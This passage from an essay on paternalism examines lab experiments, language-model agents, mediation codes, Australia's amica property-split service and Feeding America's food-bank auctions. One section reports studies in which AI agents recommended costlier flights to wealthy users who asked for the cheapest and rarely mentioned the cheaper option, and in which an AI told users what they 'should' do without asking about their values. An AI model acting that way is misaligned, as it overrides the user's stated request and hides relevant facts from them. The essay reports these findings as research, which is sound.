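The people setting the options had no money at stake, and they could send advice or a warning instead of removing an option. The later participants ranked all three options before they knew which were available, so removing one couldn't spare them any temptation. Across the main menus, 38 per cent of the people setting the options never removed one. When the others removed an option, they said 65 per cent of the time that the smaller menu was better for the later participant.

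Economists often justify such limits by pointing to present bias, the pull of an immediate reward. If that had been the participants' reason, they should have intervened less when the researchers delayed every payment by a week. They intervened about as often, so they seem to have disapproved of impatience in general. They did take some account of the other person's view, letting an impatient person who was happy that way have about 31 cents more today than one who often regretted his decisions.

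Their own tastes also mattered. Among those who restricted others at all, the most patient people allowed about €1 less today than the least patient. The most patient also expected others to be patient, so they thought their strict limits would rarely make a difference. In the most patient quarter, 29.5 per cent underestimated how many people their limits would affect, compared with 9.0 per cent in the least patient quarter. The sums were small, but the pattern extended to real policies, with lighter drinkers giving more support to raising alcohol taxes in a neighbouring country. A mediator's estimate of what is good for Ben may be similarly biased towards what its designers would want for themselves, and the designers may not notice.

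### When the other person knows the facts

Grossmann (2024), in *Knowledge and Freedom*, tested whether people follow Mill's reasoning about the bridge. A later participant had to choose between a certain €15 and a lottery with an 80 per cent chance of €20 and otherwise nothing. The person in charge knew the odds and could impose either option. In an experiment with 600 people in charge, 22 per cent imposed an option when the participant didn't know the odds, and about 8 per cent did so when the participant knew them. An earlier experiment with 300 people varied the information in smaller steps, and people again intervened less often when the participant had more of it.

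About 80 per cent of participants told the other person the odds when they had the chance. VoxEU, an economics website, describes similar results from the United States: over 85 per cent of participants corrected someone's misunderstanding, and only about a third removed the risky option. In Grossmann's experiment, though, people who imposed an option were 30 percentage points less likely to share the odds.

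Mill's passer-by acts on what the walker wants. To see whether people would do the same, Grossmann told some participants which option an uninformed person would have picked if he had known the odds. Participants who imposed an option seem to have given their own taste about as much weight as that person's. They imposed the certain sum 79.6 per cent of the time when both preferred it, but the lottery only 52.2 per cent of the time when both preferred that. In nearly half of the latter cases, then, they imposed a safe option that neither of them wanted. Grossmann suggests that they feared the regret that might follow a loss. A mediator that expects complaints when things go badly has a similar reason to choose the safe option for other people.

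*Paternalism in Groups* (2023) found that groups leave others more freedom than individuals do, partly because members are reluctant to propose an intervention in front of the rest, even if they would intervene alone. An AI mediator that decides by itself lacks this restraint.

### Language models that choose for people

The way options are presented can affect an AI system's choices. *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (Cherep et al., 2026) tested leading language models with defaults, suggestions and highlighted information. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* sums up this line of work as showing that AI agents are more susceptible than humans to nudges designed for humans. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), which had 17 models shop for users, also found strong effects of ratings, prices and the order of the options. A mediator built on one of these models might estimate Ben's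 welfare differently if someone listed the rotas in another order.

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared what an AI can learn from people's statements with what it can learn from their choices. They had 267 American adults choose between 13 pairs of lotteries, write instructions for an AI agent, and then choose between 13 similar pairs. They used Claude Opus 4.5 to predict the second set of choices.

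| What the model knew about the person | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| The 13 choices | 74% |

The gap between statements and choices is small on average, but it varies from person to person. Choices worked better for 46 per cent of people and instructions for 28 per cent. When people had to pick one method and the two weren't tied, 56 per cent picked the better one, which is not significantly better than chance. When a person's instructions and past choices pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4 49 per cent. Whoever picks a mediator's model therefore partly decides how much people's statements count.

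Ellis and Huang measured success by whether the model matched people's later choices, so a model could score well by predicting a bad choice. Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Et Tu, Brute?*, looked at cases where an agent departs from a clear request. They gave 13 models access to the profiles and emails of 32 invented users and asked for recommendations on flights, health insurance and doctoral programmes. Eight of the models recommended more expensive options to wealthier users who made the same request as everyone else. Some did so even when the user asked for the cheapest flight. In that case, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poorer ones, from a list that started at $91. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the gap was about $20.

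These agents were representatives, but a mediator with access to people's emails could make the same mistake. It is hard to say whether this counts as paternalism. Priyanshu and colleagues suspect that the models read "cheapest" as cheap for someone with that much money, which would mean they misunderstood the request rather than judged what was good for the user. The researchers also didn't measure whether the wealthy users would have been happier with the better seats. Users would have had trouble noticing the mistake, because the models rarely mentioned that a cheaper flight was available.

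### An illustrative rule for statements and estimates

Statements and estimates can be biased (off in the same direction on average), noisy (scattered around their average), or both. Suppose the best number of late shifts for Ben this month is w. His statement is off by b on average, with variance t. The mediator's estimate is off by c on average, with variance v.

Suppose too that the harm grows with the square of the miss, so that being two shifts out is four times as bad as being one out. The error in Ben's statement is b + e, where e is noise that averages zero. The square of this is b² + 2be + e². The middle term averages zero and the last averages t, so following the statement has an expected loss of b² + t. By the same steps, following the estimate has an expected loss of c² + v. The mediator should follow the statement when

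b² + t < c² + v

Say Ben asks for one shift too many on average, with a variance of 1, while the mediator's estimate is right on average but has a variance of 4. The mean squared error is 2 if the mediator follows Ben's request and 4 if it follows its own estimate. So even an unbiased mediator that is right that Ben tends to ask for too much can do him more harm by overriding him.

The mediator could also combine the statement and the estimate. If both are unbiased and their errors are independent, giving the statement a weight of a and the estimate a weight of 1 − a makes the expected loss a²t + (1 − a)²v. The best weight on the statement is v/(v + t). When t = 1 and v = 4, this weight is 0.8 and the expected loss is also 0.8, compared with 1 for the statement alone.

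In practice the errors are often correlated, because much of what the mediator knows about Ben comes from Ben. If their correlation is 0.5 in this example, the best weight on the statement is 1, and the estimate adds nothing.

### How Ben can undo the correction

These calculations assume that Ben's statement doesn't depend on how the mediator uses it. Suppose he knows w but wants w + 1 because of the overtime, and he learns that the outcome will be 0.8 times his statement plus 0.2 times an unbiased estimate of w. If he honestly asks for w + 1, he can expect to get w + 0.8. If he asks for w + 1.25, he can expect 0.8(w + 1.25) + 0.2w, which is w + 1.

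Giving his statement less weight doesn't help. At a weight of 0.2, he would ask for w + 5. If the mediator subtracts a shift from every request, he asks for one more. The correction then takes shifts only from people who answer honestly.

### Limits instead of overrides

A limit on Ben's choices is harder to get around. Suppose w is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, and the mediator knows that Ben always wants one shift more than is good for him. It lets him choose any number up to 9. When w is below 8, he chooses w + 1, and the loss is 1. When w is above 8, he chooses 9, the average of w's possible values in that range, and the expected loss is ⅓. Since w is below 8 four times out of five, the overall expected loss is about 0.87.

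| What the mediator does | Expected loss if Ben is honest | Expected loss if Ben exaggerates to get his way |
|---|---|---|
| Gives Ben what he asks for | 1 | 1 |
| Combines 0.8 of the statement with 0.2 of the estimate | 0.80 | 1.16 |
| Follows the estimate | 4 | 4 |
| Lets Ben choose up to 9 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

If Ben exaggerates, the combination is worse than no correction, because his exaggeration cancels the correction but not the noise in the estimate. The limit does slightly better than giving him what he asks for. The mediator would do best to follow the estimate if its variance were below 0.87 and Ben couldn't influence it.

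Economists call this the problem of delegation. In the late 1970s, Bengt Holmström studied a principal who lets a better-informed agent decide but can limit the agent's options. Manuel Amador, Iván Werning and George-Marios Angeletos applied the idea to saving in *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (2006), which considers people who expect to be tempted to overspend but don't yet know how much they will need. Under certain conditions, the best policy is to require a minimum level of saving and let people choose freely above it. Nobody then has to judge whether a particular purchase is a real need or a temptation.

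Ambuehl and colleagues derive a similar limit for someone who wants to help others but doesn't know exactly what is best for them. If people err only by being too impatient, the helper may set a minimum level of patience but should never set a maximum. In their experiment, 45 per cent of the people in charge restricted others in this way.

People can also use limits to control their AI agents. When users in the study by Priyanshu and colleagues gave a maximum price in dollars instead of asking for the cheapest option, the gap between rich and poor users nearly disappeared for most of the capable models, but not for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

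### The value of deciding for oneself

The rule assumes a single best outcome w, but for the coffee mug there may be only a range. Even where w exists, someone has to measure the errors. If Ben's preference is adaptive, b may be very large, and the mediator can't tell that from his statements alone. Its own bias c is no easier for it to measure, as the patient people in Cologne showed.

The rule's most important omission is that Ben may have reason to care who decides, as well as how many shifts he gets. If we add a term k for the value of deciding for himself, the mediator follows his statement when b² + t < c² + v + k. Suppose Ben's bias is 2 and the other numbers stay as they were. Without k, the left side is 5 and the right side is 4, so the mediator should override him, but any k above 1 reverses that. For Mill, when an informed adult makes a choice about his own life, k is so large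 that the other terms don't matter. In the bridge case, k is close to zero because the walker never decided to fall in.

Much of people's readiness to give up decisions seems to come from the effort of making them, so that readiness may not mean that k is usually small. In experiments by Dykstra, Exley and colleagues (2025), participants gave up control of an investment decision 55 per cent of the time when keeping it meant making a new choice, but only 31 per cent of the time when it meant that a choice they had already made would stand. A mediator that keeps Ben's earlier answers and asks him only about what has changed would learn more about how much he wants to decide.

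*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, describes users who repeatedly asked an AI for permission on spending, dating or careers. The AI told them what they "should" and "must" do without asking about their own values, and they often accepted its standards as their own. It is less clear how much such advice changes what people do. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) found that neither AI nor human advice changed participants' behaviour when something was at stake for them. But advice can change what people say without changing what they do, and a mediator relies on what they say. If Ben asks the system which rota he should want and then requests that one, it learns nothing about him that it hadn't already assumed.

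## Human mediators in divorce and environmental disputes

Human mediators also influence what people ask for, and they disagree about how much they should. Lawrence Susskind, in *Environmental Mediation and the Accountability Problem* (1981), proposed that environmental mediators should be responsible for the fairness of the deals they help to make. Joseph Stulberg replied in *The Theory and Practice of Mediation* (1981) that this duty would destroy the neutrality that makes people trust a mediator. Neither wanted mediators to have the power to impose a settlement.

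### People who are not at the table

When a union and an employer bargain, the law determines who takes part, and both sides expect to meet again in a few years. If they like the contract and it holds, people assume the mediator did a good job. Susskind thought mediation of a dispute over a dam or a power station should face a stricter test, because many more people have a stake and the damage can be permanent. He studied three settlements and listed harms they might cause people who had no part in them.

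| Dispute | Possible harm to people outside the talks |
|---|---|
| A dam on the Snoqualmie River, near Seattle | New limits on building push development into other parts of the region |
| Switching the Brayton Point power station in Massachusetts from oil to coal | Acid rain gets worse across the Northeast |
| The Foothills water project, near Denver | Water runs short and housing costs more |

In Denver, local environmental groups joined the talks only after the main parties had agreed on the basics, and water users never got to choose a representative. In all three cases the mediators worked hard to find terms the participants would accept, and none seemed very concerned about people outside the talks.

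Susskind concluded that environmental mediators should make sure someone protects the interests of absent people. He thought they should probably withdraw if a party seeks a deal that would be unjust to anyone, present or absent. He also wanted them to consider whether the parties had missed a deal that would be better for all of them, since he doubted the parties could judge this by themselves. His evidence of harm is weak, because the costs in the table are predictions. He also admits that he can't tell from the records whether any of the mediators would have withdrawn over an unjust deal.

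### What people will tell a mediator

Suppose a party makes a demand only because one of its factions insists on it. The party can't admit this to the other side, but it can tell a neutral mediator. The mediator can then argue against the demand in front of everyone, so that the party can drop it without losing face. Stulberg points out that a mediator with a preferred outcome might use the secret against the party, so the party would hesitate to share it. This is the same incentive problem as in mechanism design. A mediator who takes responsibility for a fair result may learn less about what each side wants, and so find it harder to tell what would be fair.

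A recent case gives him some support. *MedAIting with the Mediators* (Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues, 2026) draws on an interview with a mediator who had worked with Central American and Armenian students after violent clashes at their school. His junior colleague, who shared a background with the Central American students, got drawn into their Spanish slang and began telling students that what they had done was wrong. The Armenian students withdrew, and the mediation stalled.

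The Denver talks are evidence for the opposite view. The mediator, Congressman Timothy Wirth, had publicly backed one side's position before he stepped in, but the parties still reached a deal. Stulberg responds, without evidence, that the parties may have hidden things from Wirth and that the deal might last only as long as Wirth's political influence.

Stulberg also asks who authorised the mediator to block a deal that the parties want. To be sure that a better one exists, the mediator would have to forecast jobs, tax revenue and population under every possible plan. This is a good objection to giving mediators a veto, but mediators can help people find better deals without one. In an example from mediation textbooks, two people want the same orange. One needs the pulp and the other the rind, so cutting it in half is a waste. A mediator can find this out by asking why they want the orange,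 then suggest that one take the pulp and the other the rind. They can still turn the suggestion down.

His argument is less convincing about people who are absent from the mediation. He thinks a mediator can't act for them without knowing who they are or what they would have said. He wants the mediator to remind the parties about outsiders who could block the deal, but this protects people with good lawyers much better than people without them. If mediation can't secure the public interest, he argues, we should use a different procedure. But the people who choose the procedure may gain from leaving others out.

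A neutral mediator does not make the bargaining equal either. In one of Stulberg's examples, a union wants five more days of holiday and the employer wants longer hours. The mediator tells the union privately that the employer will concede little on holidays, and suggests asking for the day after Thanksgiving off, with the hours made up later. He gives no opinion on whether five more days would be fair. His advice depends on what the employer will accept, so a union with less bargaining power would get more discouraging advice. The Nash product also reflects bargaining power, because it favours whoever would do better without a deal.

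Stulberg and Susskind differ least over how a mediator should respond to an unjust agreement. Stulberg imagines an employer and a union that agree on a racially discriminatory hiring policy. The mediator should ask whether it is legal, whether they would want everyone to act this way, whether the authorities will let it stand and whether it is really in their interest. If they persist, the mediator can withdraw. Stulberg treats this as a matter of personal conscience, whereas Susskind treats it as part of the job. Stulberg criticises Susskind's mediator for being unpredictable, but his own is less predictable on this point. Parties can find out in advance what a job requires and complain if the mediator doesn't do it, but they can't easily predict a stranger's conscience.

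After more than twenty years of environmental mediation, Susskind still listed it as an open question in *Building Consensus* whether future generations and other hard-to-represent interests need proxies. A proxy could argue for the absent people while the mediator stayed neutral, which would answer much of Stulberg's objection, but someone would still have to decide who gets a proxy.

### What the codes allow

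American mediators' general code is closer to Stulberg's view. The *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005), from the American Arbitration Association, American Bar Association and Association for Conflict Resolution, require mediators to respect self-determination, defined as "a voluntary, uncoerced decision in which each party makes free and informed choices". Mediators must run a fair process, but they have no general duty to secure a fair result or to protect people who aren't taking part. The *Model Standards* acknowledge that a mediator can't guarantee that a choice is free and informed, but the mediator should, where appropriate, make the parties aware of the value of consulting a lawyer or another professional.

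Family mediators deal with frightened spouses and with children, and their code goes further. The Association of Family and Conciliation Courts (AFCC) and the American Bar Association set up a task force to revise it, which led to AFCC's *Model Standards for Family and Divorce Mediation* (2025).

| Situation | What the mediator does |
|---|---|
| Someone lacks the information to decide | Helps them get it, and allows time to consult a lawyer or other adviser |
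| One party may be abusing or controlling the other | Asks each of them privately about safety and freedom to decide, then adapts the process or helps them look for another one |
| The agreement looks unconscionable or unsafe | Suspends or ends the mediation |
| The couple have children | Helps them discuss the children's best interests and how to hear the children's views |
| A child may be suffering maltreatment | Follows any legal duty to report it, and considers stopping |

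An agreement is unconscionable if it is so one-sided that a court might refuse to enforce it. Even then, the mediator may not impose a better one. Stopping the mediation works like the limits in the previous section, since it rules out the worst deals and leaves the rest to the parties. But the limit is weak, because the couple can still sign the same deal without a mediator.

Neither code has the force of law unless a court or regulator adopts it. The task force expected the American Bar Association's House of Delegates to consider the family standards in February 2026, but the association's *Daily Journal* (2026) for that meeting lists no action on them. Exon warns in *Mediation Standards of Conduct* that such codes may be a roadmap "without any teeth". Susskind asked in 1981 how people could chastise, sue or fire a bad mediator, and a code alone doesn't give them a way to do so.

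### How practice departs from training

Mediators in the United States typically get about 40 hours of training, which often doesn't prepare them for the case in front of them. Garcia Ayala and colleagues interviewed 21 mediators, 16 in the United States and five in the United Arab Emirates, with an average of almost 14 years of experience. One workplace mediator said she sometimes breaks the rules when it feels right, even in front of her boss. Mediators learn to leave solutions to the parties, but some who handle business disputes and small claims recommend terms themselves.

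One mediator described a divorce in which "the husband wanted the wife on the street". He worked on the husband until the couple reached what he considered a fair agreement. His description is too brief to tell whether the wife had been resisting her husband's terms or was ready to accept them. If she had been resisting, the mediator was helping her get more of what she wanted at her husband's expense. If she was ready to accept, he was protecting her from her own choice. A divorce mediator in the same study thought that even pushing a couple towards agreement would be overstepping.

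Another divorce mediator accepts some clients who show signs of having suffered domestic violence, although standard protocols call for referring them elsewhere. Some of these clients know that a court might give them more, but they would rather take less and get out, because a long court case would keep them married to the abuser. Ending the mediation to protect such a client would deny her the quicker divorce she has chosen.

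Feinberg would ask whether her choice is voluntary enough. Fear makes this hard to judge, because it is a good reason to leave quickly but also a reason to doubt that she is choosing freely. AFCC's standards allow for such cases, provided the mediator has asked her privately whether she feels safe and able to decide. The mediator can also miss the abuse. Garcia Ayala and colleagues report that some screening tools for partner violence detect as few as 30 per cent of cases.

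The interviews are good evidence that experienced mediators interfere more than their training suggests, but not that clients benefit from it. The researchers spoke only to mediators, who had good reason to remember the times when breaking a rule worked.

### When consent is not enough

Susskind's proposal gives mediators two duties that need different justifications. Checking whether the parties could have done better for themselves means second-guessing their judgement about their own interests, while asking about future water users protects people who haven't agreed to anything.

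Suppose a wife understands that a court would probably give her half of the couple's property, and she freely accepts a third. Overruling her for her own good would be paternalism. Now suppose that she and her husband agree that their six-year-old will spend alternate weeks in towns 200 miles apart. Their choice may be just as informed and free, but the child has to live with the result. A judge who rejects this plan is protecting the child rather than the parents. Mill's principle therefore allows interference with the custody plan but not with the property settlement.

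When a court in England and Wales decides a question about a child's upbringing, section 1 of the Children Act 1989 requires it to treat the child's welfare as its "paramount consideration". The parents' wishes count only so far as they affect the child. In Sen's terms, the child's welfare is the informational basis of the decision.

If the parents disagree about where a child should live or whom the child should see, the judge must work through a checklist. It covers the child's needs, age and background, any harm the child has suffered or may suffer, the likely effect of a change, how capable the parents are, and what orders the court could make. It also includes the child's own wishes and feelings, "considered in the light of his age and understanding". The judge therefore treats the child's stated preference as evidence of what would be good for the child, and gives it more weight at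 fourteen than at five. A judge who goes against a fourteen-year-old's wishes for the child's own good is being paternalistic towards the child, not the parents.

If the parents agree, the judge doesn't have to go through the checklist, but the child's welfare is still paramount. The judge can refuse the order they ask for and can make one neither requested, which no mediator may do. But under the Act, a judge may make an order only if that would be better for the child than making none. Parents usually know their child far better than a judge does.

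This check works only if someone brings the agreement to court. Until 2014, courts in England and Wales had to consider the arrangements that divorcing parents proposed for their children. Parliament abolished that requirement, and parents who agree can now usually settle matters without a judge seeing their plans.

The Denver water users had no voice in the talks either, but someone could have asked them what they wanted. A mediator has little excuse for estimating the welfare of people who can speak for themselves. Babies and people not yet born can't say what they want, so someone has to estimate their welfare, and the important question is who. Parents have the best information about a baby, but they also have their own interests in the outcome. A representative appointed by the court knows less but also has less to gain. AFCC's standards require a mediator to tell any such representative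 that the mediation is taking place and, subject to local rules or the parents' consent, to pass on the parts of the agreement that concern the child.

### An automated version in Australia

Separating couples in Australia can use an online service called amica that suggests how to split their property. National Legal Aid and the Legal Services Commission of South Australia launched it in June 2020 with government funding (Attorney-General's Department, *amica*). Legal Futures' *Australia uses AI to help separating couples split assets* describes it as suited to couples who get on fairly well and whose affairs are not complex.

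A couple first answers a few questions to see whether the service suits them. Both partners then enter information about their relationship, children and property. According to amica's *A smart and simple way to separate*, the calculation takes into account how long they were together, their ages, health and earnings, what each contributed (including childcare), who will look after the children, and what each will need in future. They can upload documents to back up their figures, and they must agree on what they own and owe.

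The system then suggests a percentage for each partner. An example in amica's *Fairly divide up your money and property* gives one partner 45 per cent, or $450,000, and the other 55 per cent. AAP's *Why more Aussies are letting AI organise their divorce* reports that the system draws on decisions in Australian family court cases. The system therefore predicts a likely legal settlement, rather than what the partners want or what would be good for them. The partners express their preferences afterwards, when they accept or change the percentages and choose who gets which item. Someone who cares more about the car than the savings can ask for it then.

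Suppose the partner with the suggested 45 per cent had planned to ask for 35. If she hadn't known what a court would probably give her, she can now correct her request. If she knew and would still rather have a quick settlement, she can change the figure back. The system doesn't override her in either case, but its suggestion may still influence her too much, as defaults influence people saving for retirement. One mediator told Garcia Ayala and colleagues about seeing an AI system suggest a settlement figure that anchored and stalled the negotiation.

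Past cases also become a worse guide when the law changes. Since June 2025, Australian courts have had to consider the economic effect of family violence when they divide property (Compare Divorce Lawyers, *Property Settlement After Separation*, 2026). A prediction based only on older decisions could underestimate the share due to a partner whose earnings had suffered because of abuse.

Court review is optional. The couple can download their agreement and stop there, or use amica to prepare an application for consent orders, which make the agreement binding. Under the Family Law Act 1975, the court may make these property orders only if satisfied that the division is "just and equitable", even when both partners want it. Refusing the orders to protect a partner who knowingly accepted less would be paternalistic, and it could send her back to the long dispute she was trying to avoid. Couples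 can instead sign a binding financial agreement, which no judge has to approve. Each partner must then get independent legal advice, so the safeguard is a lawyer for each of them instead of a neutral reviewer.

By January 2025, couples had used amica for 10,200 matters, including 2,200 property divisions and more than 500 parenting plans, according to AAP. These figures don't measure whether couples were satisfied with the results a year later. The service was still running in 2026, and it now includes a version that one partner can use alone by entering only their own details and an estimate of the other's finances. Someone who might otherwise accept the first offer could use it to find out where she stands before the negotiation starts.

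Unlike the property splits, the parenting plans directly affect a child, who isn't a user of the service and has no say, while both parents have a say at every step. If the parents don't ask for a court order, no judge has to consider whether the plan is good for the child.

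## Food banks that moved from a need formula to bidding

People who depend on donated food rarely have a say in how it is divided between regions. In the United States, Feeding America makes part of that decision. The charity collects surplus food from manufacturers and distributors and passes it on to about 200 regional food banks, most of which supply local pantries and soup kitchens. Until 2005, Feeding America estimated how much food each food bank needed and chose what to offer. Since then, the food banks have bid for food with an internal currency, which Feeding America hands out according to estimated need.

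### A queue based on need

Canice Prendergast, a University of Chicago economist who helped design the bidding system, describes it and the need formula it replaced in *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (2017). Under the formula, Feeding America gave each food bank a Goal Factor, roughly the number of poor people in its area compared with the national average. The food bank that had received the least relative to its Goal Factor went to the front of a queue. When a donor offered a truckload of food, Feeding America called that food bank, which had four to six hours to accept and had to pay for the transport. A load it refused usually still counted as food received, because Feeding America wanted to discourage refusals. Donors might stop calling if nobody emptied their warehouses.

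The queue worked well by its own standard, since a food bank with a 1 per cent higher Goal Factor received 1.01 per cent more food by weight. But a pound of potato crisps counted the same as a pound of peanut butter, and Feeding America knew little about the food that came from other donors, which made up about three-quarters of the food banks' supplies. Feeding America offered potatoes to the Idaho Food Bank when Idaho already had a warehouse full of them. Staff could sometimes guess that an offer was pointless, such as when a food bank in California was next in line for tinned fruit in North Carolina. They usually made the offer anyway to avoid any appearance of favouritism, according to a draft of *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (Prendergast 2016).

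### How the bidding works

A committee of food bank directors, Feeding America staff and Chicago academics spent more than a year designing a replacement for the need formula. One of the directors, John Arnold, told Prendergast, "I am a socialist. That's why I run a food bank." He opposed using a market but agreed to listen. Selling the food for dollars would have shown which food banks wanted it most, but those in the poorest areas might have had the least to spend. The committee instead created the Choice System, in which food banks use an artificial currency called shares that they can spend only on donated food.

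Each food bank began with shares in proportion to its Goal Factor. Feeding America lists the available truckloads online, and food banks enter bids without seeing anyone else's. Bidding closes twice a day, and the highest bidder pays what it bid and collects the food. At midnight, Feeding America returns the day's spending to all the food banks, again in proportion to Goal Factor. If they spent 10,000 shares that day, a food bank with 2 per cent of the total Goal Factor gets 200, even if it bought nothing. Food banks can save their shares, but Feeding America stops giving shares to any food bank that has 200,000. To keep prices steady over the years, it issues more shares when the supply of food grows.

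Unpopular loads can have negative prices. A food bank may bid as low as −2,000 shares, meaning it would receive 2,000 shares for taking the food. Under the queue, staff had to pressure food banks to accept such loads.

Several rules protect small food banks, some of which have only a few employees. Because the bids are sealed, a large food bank gains nothing by paying someone to watch the website and outbid everyone at the last minute. Small food banks can bid jointly and split a truckload. Those with a below-median Goal Factor can borrow shares without interest and repay them with at least half of what they receive each night. A food bank can also ask a Feeding America employee to bid for it, or appeal to a Fairness and Equity Committee for more shares if the formula misses something, such as the closure of a local factory. From 2008 to 2011, about 11 per cent of winning bids used credit.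 By then no food bank had delegated its bidding except to cover a director's holiday, and the appeals committee had never met.

Food banks can also sell food they got elsewhere, with a 10 per cent tax on each sale. The designers wanted to account for some food banks having much more generous local donors than others, but every statistical measure they considered had obvious exceptions. They taxed sales instead, because a food bank with food to sell probably has plenty.

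Prendergast wanted winners to pay only the second-highest bid, which in a single sale gives bidders no reason to bid less than the load is worth to them. Other members thought "you pay what you bid" was clearer, so food banks pay their full bid and have a reason to bid low, as Peter does when he bargains for the piano. Bidding still discourages exaggeration. Ben could multiply his scores by ten without giving anything up, but a food bank that bids ten times as much pays ten times as much if it wins, and has less left for the next load.

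### Forty-nine pounds of produce for a pound of cereal

Before bidding began, Feeding America knew that food banks liked cereal, but not how much. Between 2005 and 2011, one pound of cereal cost as many shares as 49 pounds of fresh produce. Pasta and nappies cost nearly as much as cereal, at more than three times the typical price per pound, while drinks cost about 12 per cent of the typical price.

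These prices don't mean that vegetables are nearly worthless. Many food banks already had all the produce they could use before it spoiled. The price also depends on competition, so a food bank that badly needs produce can get it for almost nothing if nobody else wants that load.

Prendergast divided food into cheaper and more expensive kinds, and compared food banks that favored one or the other. The table gives average annual amounts, assuming both groups spend their shares at the same rate.

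| | Cheaper food (million lb) | More expensive food (million lb) |
|---|---|---|
| Every food bank under the old rule | 1.91 | 0.57 |
| Food banks that prefer expensive food | 1.15 | 0.69 |
| Food banks that prefer cheap food | 2.30 | 0.51 |

A pound of the more expensive food cost almost as much as seven pounds of the cheaper food, so all three combinations cost about the same. This follows from how Feeding America sets the budgets. A food bank with 1 per cent of the total Goal Factor gets 1 per cent of the shares, enough to buy about 1 per cent of every kind of food. It could have kept buying its old mix, so if it switched, it presumably thought the new mix was better.

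The food banks that preferred expensive food left more of their shares unspent, which lowered prices for the others. After allowing for this, Prendergast found that those that preferred cheap food got 66 per cent more of it than before, and 10 per cent more of the expensive food. Arnold became one of the system's keenest users and mostly bought the cheap food.

The published version of *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (Prendergast, 2022) reports that small food banks acquired 72 per cent more pounds per client than large ones. The large ones had chosen better food or saved their shares, so judging fairness by weight would make it seem that the system had got worse.

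### Estimating the gain

The supply of food grew too. According to Prendergast's draft, 192 million pounds passed through the auctions in the first seven months, compared with about 140 million in the same part of a normal year. Faster collection may have encouraged donors, and Feeding America could accept loads it would once have struggled to place. The sudden jump suggests that the auctions caused much of the increase, though some of this food would have reached charities anyway.

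The 2022 paper estimates that the reallocation made the food 21 per cent more valuable to food banks, a gain of $115 million a year. Food banks saved another $16 million by collecting food from closer to home. Since nobody pays for the food in dollars, Prendergast needed an exchange rate between dollars and shares. He worked it out from transport costs, according to Chicago Booth's *Market Forces Can Help Fill Food Banks*. If a food bank in Chicago bids less for potatoes in Colorado than for potatoes in Iowa, the difference should equal the cost of the longer drive, at about 80 cents a mile. He estimated the gain from how much food banks departed from the old equal mix and how far they would travel for the food they wanted.

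The exchange rate between shares and dollars is uncertain. Sam Altmann, an economist at Queen Mary University of London, revisits it in *Choice by Design*. In Prendergast's data, winning bids fell by about 0.16 shares for each extra mile, which would make a share worth $5. Altmann gets a similar figure from winning bids alone. When he also accounts for losing bids, strategic bidding and decisions not to bid, he gets an average of 39 shares a mile, which would make a share worth 2 cents. He warns that the two figures are not directly comparable, and he measures the gain in tons of food instead of dollars.

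Altmann used records of 26,617 auctions from 2014 to 2017. He couldn't see what food banks had in their warehouses, so he inferred it from their bids. After winning a load, a food bank was 35 per cent less likely to bid on the same kind of food over the next few days, and the time it took to start bidding again indicated how quickly its stock ran down. He then simulated the old queue and estimated that allocating the auctions' 320 tons a day that way would have done only as much good as auctioning 215 tons. On average, 88 per cent of food banks did better under the auctions. Those that did worse tended to be ones that would accept almost anything others had turned down.

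Only 36 per cent of the improvement came from letting food banks show how much they wanted a load. Another 48 per cent came from allocating a day's loads together, so that food banks could see everything on offer before choosing. The remaining 16 per cent came from offering each load to every food bank, because under the queue there was time to offer it to only about ten.

Altmann also simulated a system that assigned food at random, in proportion to need, and let food banks refuse it only if they had exceptionally large stocks. This was worse than giving them no food, because they had to fetch and store food they had no room for. In these simulations, being able to refuse food mattered much more than being able to bid for it.

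### Why need and preference could have separate jobs

Poverty statistics give a reasonable idea of how much help an area needs, but only the food bank in Idaho knew how many potatoes it had. The Choice System uses Feeding America's estimate of need to set budgets and the food banks' bids to decide who gets which load. Setting budgets is a trade-off between food banks, because more shares for Mississippi mean fewer for everyone else. After that, Feeding America doesn't need to judge whether Idaho would be better off with potatoes or pasta.

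A model in Prendergast's draft shows how bidding can correct imbalances that Feeding America can't see. Suppose local donors provide an average of 10 pounds of staple foods per client, and Feeding America has another 4 pounds each to distribute. If extra staples do less good the more a food bank already has, every client should end up with 14 pounds. A food bank with 8 pounds per client from local donors should get 6 more, and one with 12 should get 2. Feeding America can't rely on asking food banks what they have, because the one with 12 pounds would gain by claiming to have 8. But if both have the same number of shares per client to bid with, the one with 12 will buy few staples and spend the rest of its shares on scarce foods such as cereal.

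In the model, no food bank can lower prices by bidding less. This assumption is doubtful for any single load, since Altmann counts fewer than three bidders on average. Prendergast defends it on the grounds that there are many similar loads, and a food bank that loses one can usually bid on another soon.

Artificial currencies are rare, and this one depends on unusual conditions. More than a million pounds of food arrive every day, and the food banks expect to keep bidding for years, so it makes sense to save shares for something better. If Ana and Ben had shares but only one rota to settle, neither would have a reason to save any, so both would bid everything and whoever had more would win. Shares would be more useful if Ana and Ben needed a new rota every week.

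### A system under strain

Conditions have become less favourable because discount shops now buy much of the surplus that manufacturers used to give away, which has lowered the quality of donations. In the Chicago Booth article, Prendergast writes that some of the wealthier food banks have "basically dropped out" and that the system needs some re-engineering. Around 2015, Feeding America stopped auctioning fresh produce and began sending it directly to one or two urban food banks that had been taking almost all of it.

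Altmann found that a few food banks spent more than the formula should have allowed. The one that exceeded it most served a known food desert, an area where healthy food is hard to buy. He suspects that these food banks had used the appeals process to ask for a higher Goal Factor.

### Whose preferences, and whose budgets

Food banks place the bids, and the people who eat the food may want something else. *Mechanism Design with Delegated Bidding* (2024) points out that a food bank submits a single number for a load even though its clients may disagree about it. Many clients like fizzy drinks, for example, but a food bank may have good reasons to bid low on them because they are expensive to transport and have little nutritional value. That bid relies on the food bank's own estimate of what is good for its clients, but the auction treats it as a preference.

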